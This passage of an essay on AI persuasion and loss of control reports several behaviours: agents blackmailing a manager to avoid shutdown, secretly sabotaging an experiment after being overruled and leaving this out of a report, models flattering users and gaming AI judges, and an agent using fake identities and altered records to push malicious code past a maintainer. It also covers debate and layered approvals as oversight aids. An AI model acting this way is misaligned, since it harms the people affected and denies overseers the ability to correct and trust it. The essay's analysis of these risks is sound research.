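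OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025 and withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

The same thing can happen when the judge is an AI system. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its solutions. As training continued, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct solutions fell. The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge faster. This is some of the most direct evidence that a wider intelligence gap makes oversight harder, although both the model and the judge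 were AI systems.

### Threats and sabotage in simulations

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI agents would harm a company to protect themselves. In one scenario, an agent managing a fictional company's email learned that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted a message threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The Decoder reported that in a text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly as often, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta about 80 per cent of the time.

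Blackmail of this kind takes very little intelligence. Anyone who had read the manager's email could have made the same threat, so the agent's power came from its access to the email. The test can't show whether blackmail would work, because the manager wasn't real and couldn't give in or call the police. The researchers had also put the secret and the shutdown together in the test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would threaten anyone in ordinary use.

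*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. The researchers looked for other failures and found several. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. The other 11 models interfered secretly only once in 220 runs in total. Many of them halted or changed the work without permission, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs, but they told the team.

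The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison may be unfair to that model. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that the situation might be a test. In the run they describe most fully, its routine summary reported the experiment as a success and left out its own interference. It admitted the interference when the project leader asked directly whether the run had followed the approved plan. This is one transcript, so it is limited evidence that direct questions can reveal what routine summaries omit.

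Some of the interference looks well meant. In another simulation, a company founder was misleading his investors about how much money was left. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned them while he was away, although he had told it to stop acting. Many people would approve, but the founder had still lost control of the agent on his laptop. If an agent overrides people only when it thinks they are doing wrong, its reliability depends on how well it judges wrongdoing.

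### Two attempts on real maintainers

Open-source software provides real cases. Volunteers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept, so a maintainer has the same kind of power over code an agent submits as the engineer has over the logs.

In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as the software developer Willison (2026) recorded at the time. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, but he did not reverse it.

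The post was real, but it is less clear how far the agent acted on its own. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to what appears to be a copy on Longterm Wiki of Shambaugh's account. The operator had given the agent its own accounts, switched it between models from several companies, and left it running for six days after the post appeared. The operator's instructions may have encouraged the attack. Press coverage also needs care, because Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica admitted printing quotations from him that AI had made up.

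A more serious case happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The targets were simulated, but the agents could use the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

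In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. The agent also sent harmful files to other people. One member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

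Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistent attempts to complete the exercise. The set-up made this more likely, because AISI had not forbidden agents to contact people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look as if no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

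The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it did not, the incident is weaker evidence about what it would knowingly do to a person, though the maintainer faced the same pressure either way. Most of what is known comes from AISI's investigation of its own mistake, and Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests. AISI plans an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

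The timing matters for premise 5, which says that people could not correct the result in time. The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days, until AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic through general monitoring on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. The problem was easy to correct once they knew about it, so nearly all of the delay was in detecting it.

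### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also defend an AI system that has made no known attempt to recruit them. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a more capable model. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

GPT-4o was less intelligent than its replacement and, in most respects, than the people who missed it. Its influence came from its warm manner and from months of conversation with a huge number of people. These users could put pressure on the company that oversaw the model, though they did not oversee it themselves. Christiano expects an AI in conflict with a company to recruit human allies, and this case suggests that some people might side with an AI without being recruited.

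The case does not show that GPT-4o manipulated anyone. Some users preferred its writing or had built their work around it, and customers often complain when a company withdraws a product they like. OpenAI also kept control throughout, since it chose to bring the model back and later to retire it. A dangerous model with equally devoted users would be harder to withdraw, because the company would have to convince them of a danger they had never experienced.

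### Debate as an aid to judges

A judge who hears from a single AI adviser has to find its errors alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested AI debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

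| Judges | Correct with no help (%) | Correct with one adviser (%) | Correct with a debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| AI models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, this time using only AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill gave more help to the debater arguing for the true answer. But when a single AI advised the judges with no opponent, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate. Persuasive skill can help or harm an overseer, depending on whether the AI faces an equally skilled opponent.

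The judges in this experiment lacked only information, and the genuine quotations supplied some of it. Khan and colleagues warn that without confirmed quotations, a debater could have made up a different story to fit the wrong answer. An overseer of a more intelligent system might have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Earlier tests closer to that situation, in mathematics, coding and logic, found that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

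People who already hold a wrong belief are another hard case. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with existing views about COVID-19 reached 70.1 per cent accuracy with debate, while AI judges imitating such people reached 78.5 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

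The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it should, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the other, so the difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance. Even 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than tossing a coin. Groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined their members' separate judgements and gave confident ones more weight. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

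Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, they tended to go along with the majority, and their accuracy did not improve. The accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. This somewhat supports giving overseers AI assistants from different developers.

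Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. A critic argued that each solution was wrong, and the judge read both sides. The judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer than it did without a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 without it and 77.3 when the training used the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also didn't fall as training continued, as it had without one.

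This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The participants who chatted with AI about policy also changed their views more when it wrote more. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The engineer's company could have a second system argue against each request for log access, but the company would need to cap the length of both sides' arguments and give her evidence she could check.

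### What the failed attempts show

Manipulation does not require an intelligence gap. Small models misled capable evaluators after ordinary training, and a blackmailer needs only a secret.

The two attempts to manipulate maintainers failed, but two failures are weak evidence that such attempts can't work. If each had a one-in-three chance of success, both would fail 44 per cent of the time. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Failed attempts are also easier to discover than successful ones, since a maintainer who approves malicious code may never learn that it was malicious. This matters less for AISI's 122 runs, because its staff reviewed the full record of what the agents did.

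The maintainers refused for different reasons, and greater intelligence would not help an AI equally against both. Shambaugh refused because the task was reserved for humans. A better argument would not have satisfied that rule, although a more convincing disguise might have got past him. The maintainer in the AISI case had to recognise that the code was malicious. A more capable system might write code whose flaw no maintainer could find, and it would then hardly need fake identities or pressure to get the code approved. Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed errors like this, accepting between 48 and 70 per cent of the wrong outputs after the models were trained.

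The attempts also don't show that stronger systems will try harder to manipulate people. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage test, one advanced model secretly interfered in more than half its runs, while ten others never did. Such a large difference between advanced models suggests that the tendency depends heavily on how developers train them. Developers can measure it before release, though a model that recognises the test may behave differently afterwards.

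## What this means for loss of control

If developers could train that tendency out of every advanced model, premise 4 would be false unless somebody directed a system to manipulate people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons, which seems plausible after the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

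### When the other premises fail

If AI never becomes decisively smarter than people, the argument from superior intellect fails at premise 1. The engineer would never face an AI that understood her far better than a colleague could. But much of what AI has already done didn't require that kind of intelligence. It beat elite debaters by writing more and faster, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face numbered in the hundreds. A system of roughly human intelligence could still send more requests than anyone can check, exploit a flaw in the permission software, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. These dangers would be easier to manage if AI stayed near human intelligence, because people with enough time could still follow what the system had done.

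Suppose instead that AI becomes vastly smarter but hardly more influential, so that premise 2 fails. The engineer then works with an AI that is superb at programming but only as persuasive as a good salesman. If it can't talk her into granting write access to the logs, it may be able to get that access by hacking. A company that had spent its whole safety budget on teaching staff to resist manipulation would not be prepared for this.

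If premise 3 fails, AI may manipulate many individuals without causing a loss of control. For example, an AI might persuade the engineer to grant it access, only for her manager to question the decision and have the access revoked the same day. Whether that happens depends on how the company arranges its approvals.

Premise 5 is a matter of degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole scheme for responding to incidents on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A company that has to rebuild all its software from old backups may spend a ruinous amount but recover. If its AI system has copied itself to computers that nobody can trace, the company may never regain control. Both outcomes count as loss of control, so the argument for worry still holds if correcting the result is possible but extremely costly.

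### One approval in two hundred attempts

The way approvals are arranged can matter a lot. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each attempt to win an improper approval has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that the system makes 200 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

Now suppose two people must approve each request and they decide independently. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01, and the chance of at least one success in 200 falls to about 2 per cent. But colleagues rarely decide independently. The second may see the engineer's signature and assume she has checked. If he approves half the requests she approves, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

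| Who must approve | Success per attempt (%) | At least one success in 200 attempts | Five different approvals, 200 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 87% | 49% |
| Two people, the second agreeing half the time once the first has | 0.5 | 63% | 10% |
| Two people deciding independently | 0.01 | 2% | 3 in a billion |

The system would have to be ten times as persuasive to get back to 87 per cent against two independent overseers, winning over each of them 10 per cent of the time. A colleague who tends to follow the engineer protects the company only as much as halving the system's persuasiveness would. The overseers' independence can therefore matter as much as the system's persuasiveness, and the company has more control over their independence. It can have the second person decide before seeing the first one's answer. It also has to give them separate sources of information,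 because even two people who never speak to each other will make the same mistake if both rely on a summary the system wrote.

The attempts would not be independent either. If 5 per cent of refusals led someone to report the request and stop the system, the system's chance of success with a single overseer would fall from 87 to about 17 per cent. But a system that learned from each refusal would do better on later attempts.

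One approval is rarely enough for lasting loss of control. Write access to the logs would let the system hide its actions, but to get beyond the company's reach it might also need money, passwords for outside computers, and permission to move large files. The last column of the table is for a system that needs five such approvals. Its figure of 3 in a billion is too low to believe, because real overseers are never that independent, and a system that already controlled the logs could make its later requests look much more convincing. Still, each approval the system needs gives the company another chance to stop it.

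### Handing over decisions

People can also lose control without anyone manipulating them. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 AI Impacts page by Katja Grace and two co-authors, argues that AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions, so people will give them most of the decisions in which competence matters. The systems will also take some decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill will let them manipulate situations. Once AI makes most decisions, humans will have lost control of the future, and the argument concludes that this future will be bad by human values.

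Manipulation could contribute to loss of control but isn't necessary for it, because people might hand over enough decisions by choice. AI Impacts notes that the argument that people could lose control may also work if AI is merely cheaper or faster than they are, rather than smarter. For example, a company might let its AI system approve its own access requests because the engineer who reviews them takes an hour to answer.

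The page's main counterargument is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far more capable than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. For example, a driver using satellite navigation still chooses the destination, even though the system chooses every turn. This argument is good for software with a narrow job, but weaker for a system that also advises the driver on where to go.

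Choosing a trustworthy adviser may itself be hard. AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who compares people training very capable AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child could not tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants were honest and which only seemed honest. Developers are better placed than the child, since they build the systems and can repeat a test thousands of times. But these advantages help less if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

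The argument's conclusion may also be wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Similarly, a patient can't control the surgeon during an operation but usually gets the operation she wanted, because patients can choose another surgeon and courts can punish negligence. Keeping control this way therefore depends on institutions that still answer to people.

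### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions might stop answering to people. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of economic output, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. Governments would need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

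This could happen even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and countries would face similar pressure. The engineer's company might keep her in charge of the logs for years, then cut her job because a competitor had cut the same one. Disempowerment could be *relative*, meaning that people decide very little, though they might be richer than ever. It could also be *absolute*, meaning that they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

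Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would rescue another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would have to be poor, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit uses "shell game" to describe repeatedly answering that some other institution will fix the problem. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all the institutions would be relying less on people at the same time.

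Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the wealth. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. Davidson expects this to concentrate power among a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but he can't see how the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would lose power too. If AI is well aligned, these leaders would have truthful advisers to warn them and only a few dozen people to negotiate with. He guesses that a future in which technical alignment succeeds and everybody still loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

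It might make little difference to the engineer whether machines or a few dozen people made all the important decisions. But only rule by machines would be loss of control under the definition used here, because the few dozen people would still control the AI.

Ownership may protect people less than Davidson thinks. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned all the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. This is good evidence for relative disempowerment but weaker evidence for absolute disempowerment, since many aristocrats stayed rich and the people who overtook them were human.

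This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the developer wants, competition could still lead developers to want things that are bad for everyone in the long run. If it means looking after humanity's interests, an aligned system would presumably warn people and help them stop. Davidson's rough notes include a version of the story in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

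Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the gradual scenarios he examines, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have noticed such changes, organised and fought over them, so he expects the path to branch and sometimes to reverse. This is a strong reason to distrust any forecast of a smooth path, but not a reason to expect the opposition to win. People can also organise on the AI's side, as those who campaigned over GPT-4o did.

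Another reply is that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this reply while defending a legal arrangement that could let AI systems accumulate resources. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can't be relied on once AI no longer needs people. On its account, they are enough only while AI's dependence on humans and what it would lose in a conflict together exceed the share of resources that humans need. It mentions mules and other draught animals in the United States, whose numbers fell steeply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mules never had a legal system, however, and the paper accepts that laws would protect humans if they still bound AI after humans had lost their leverage. Somebody would have to enforce those laws, and Kulveit and colleagues expect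 AI to take over much of the policing too.

Early evidence on how far people already defer to AI is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some, Claude wrote a user's personal messages in full, and the user apparently sent them word for word. Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though more often when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. So most users do not seem to be surrendering their judgement. But the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users rated conversations with more of it more highly, which suggests that competition for users could increase it further.

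People who rely on AI may also become unable to take back decisions they have handed to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with it.

### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report, including people from both sides of this dispute. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers, and Kapoor and Duvenaud were in the writing group. The executive summary still uses the 2025 edition's definition of loss of control, while the loss-of-control chapter uses the newer one. That chapter covers only active loss of control, so it largely leaves out gradual disempowerment.

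According to the 2026 report, loss of control would require AI systems that have sufficient capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity to do so. Persuasion is one of the seven capabilities it lists. The others include deception, evading oversight, and inferring what people believe and want. A system would probably need several of these at once. One that could persuade the engineer but couldn't carry out a long plan would gain access to the logs but little else. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is permitted to do.

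According to the report, manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight, but evidence from realistic settings is limited. One study in its table comes fairly close to an overseer's situation. It involved 108 people, realistic scenarios with 40,000-word documents and a $30 incentive. A half-hour interaction with an AI system that tried to cause errors raised the error rate by 40 percentage points. No human saboteur took part, so the study can't show whether AI was better at this than a person would have been.

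The report found limited evidence that AI manipulation outside experiments was widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. Outside experiments, reaching people often costs more than writing the message, and people have more to lose by being wrong and hear competing views. The cost of reaching people doesn't protect the engineer, who already reads the system's messages. The report leaves open whether the risk will level off or rise sharply through training and growing dependence on AI.

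The experts disagree so widely about the likelihood of loss of control that the chapter gives no overall probability. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The 2025 edition also described a middle group, who saw a modest likelihood but thought the possible severity justified attention. The 2026 report traces the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it. That resembles what Truong and colleagues found in podcast interviews, where people disagreed more about forecasts and causal claims than about values. Averaging such views into a moderate risk would be a mistake, because the experts are picturing different futures.

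The report judged that the systems of its time could not cause loss of control, but it used only evidence published before December 2025. At that point, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face and the AISI incident both happened the following summer, so that part of the assessment is out of date. AISI's staff could still stop their agents soon after noticing them, so the incident was far from a permanent loss of control.

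### What each position recommends

Anyone who accepts all five premises has a strong reason to limit AI's capabilities, because a system that could persuade any overseer would make most other safeguards unreliable. Governments could try to limit them by controlling the chips and data centres that AI needs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that such control preserves human leverage over AI. If the premises are wrong, people would give up a great deal for little protection. A limit on model size would leave part of the danger unaddressed, since developers can train small models to persuade.

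If influence depends mainly on training, it makes more sense to test for manipulation and stop rewarding it. Developers could measure how often a new model gets people to break a rule, and withhold the model if the rate is too high. The 2026 report warns that such tests can overestimate or underestimate the effect, and realistic ones raise an ethical problem because they involve manipulating people. Protecting the audience looks less promising, since labels on AI content don't seem to help and there is little evidence that teaching people about AI does.

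People who trust institutions, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would restrict what AI systems can reach and require separate approvals for dangerous actions. The report calls this layering of safeguards defence-in-depth, but it makes no policy recommendations. Layers help only if they fail independently, as the calculation about approvals shows. They also have to be maintained, so the engineer's company would have to keep paying a second approver even after he had found nothing wrong for years.

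Kulveit and colleagues worry about that kind of erosion, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They propose measuring human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI spends without human supervision. They also propose limiting AI's influence directly and strengthening human control over institutions.

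Davidson would leave most of this work until later. He argues that a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun, and that capable AI could help solve it. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Waiting makes sense if people will still be able to act once the signs are clear, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will. Davidson also has reason to want their measurements, because his plan relies on somebody noticing the problem in time.
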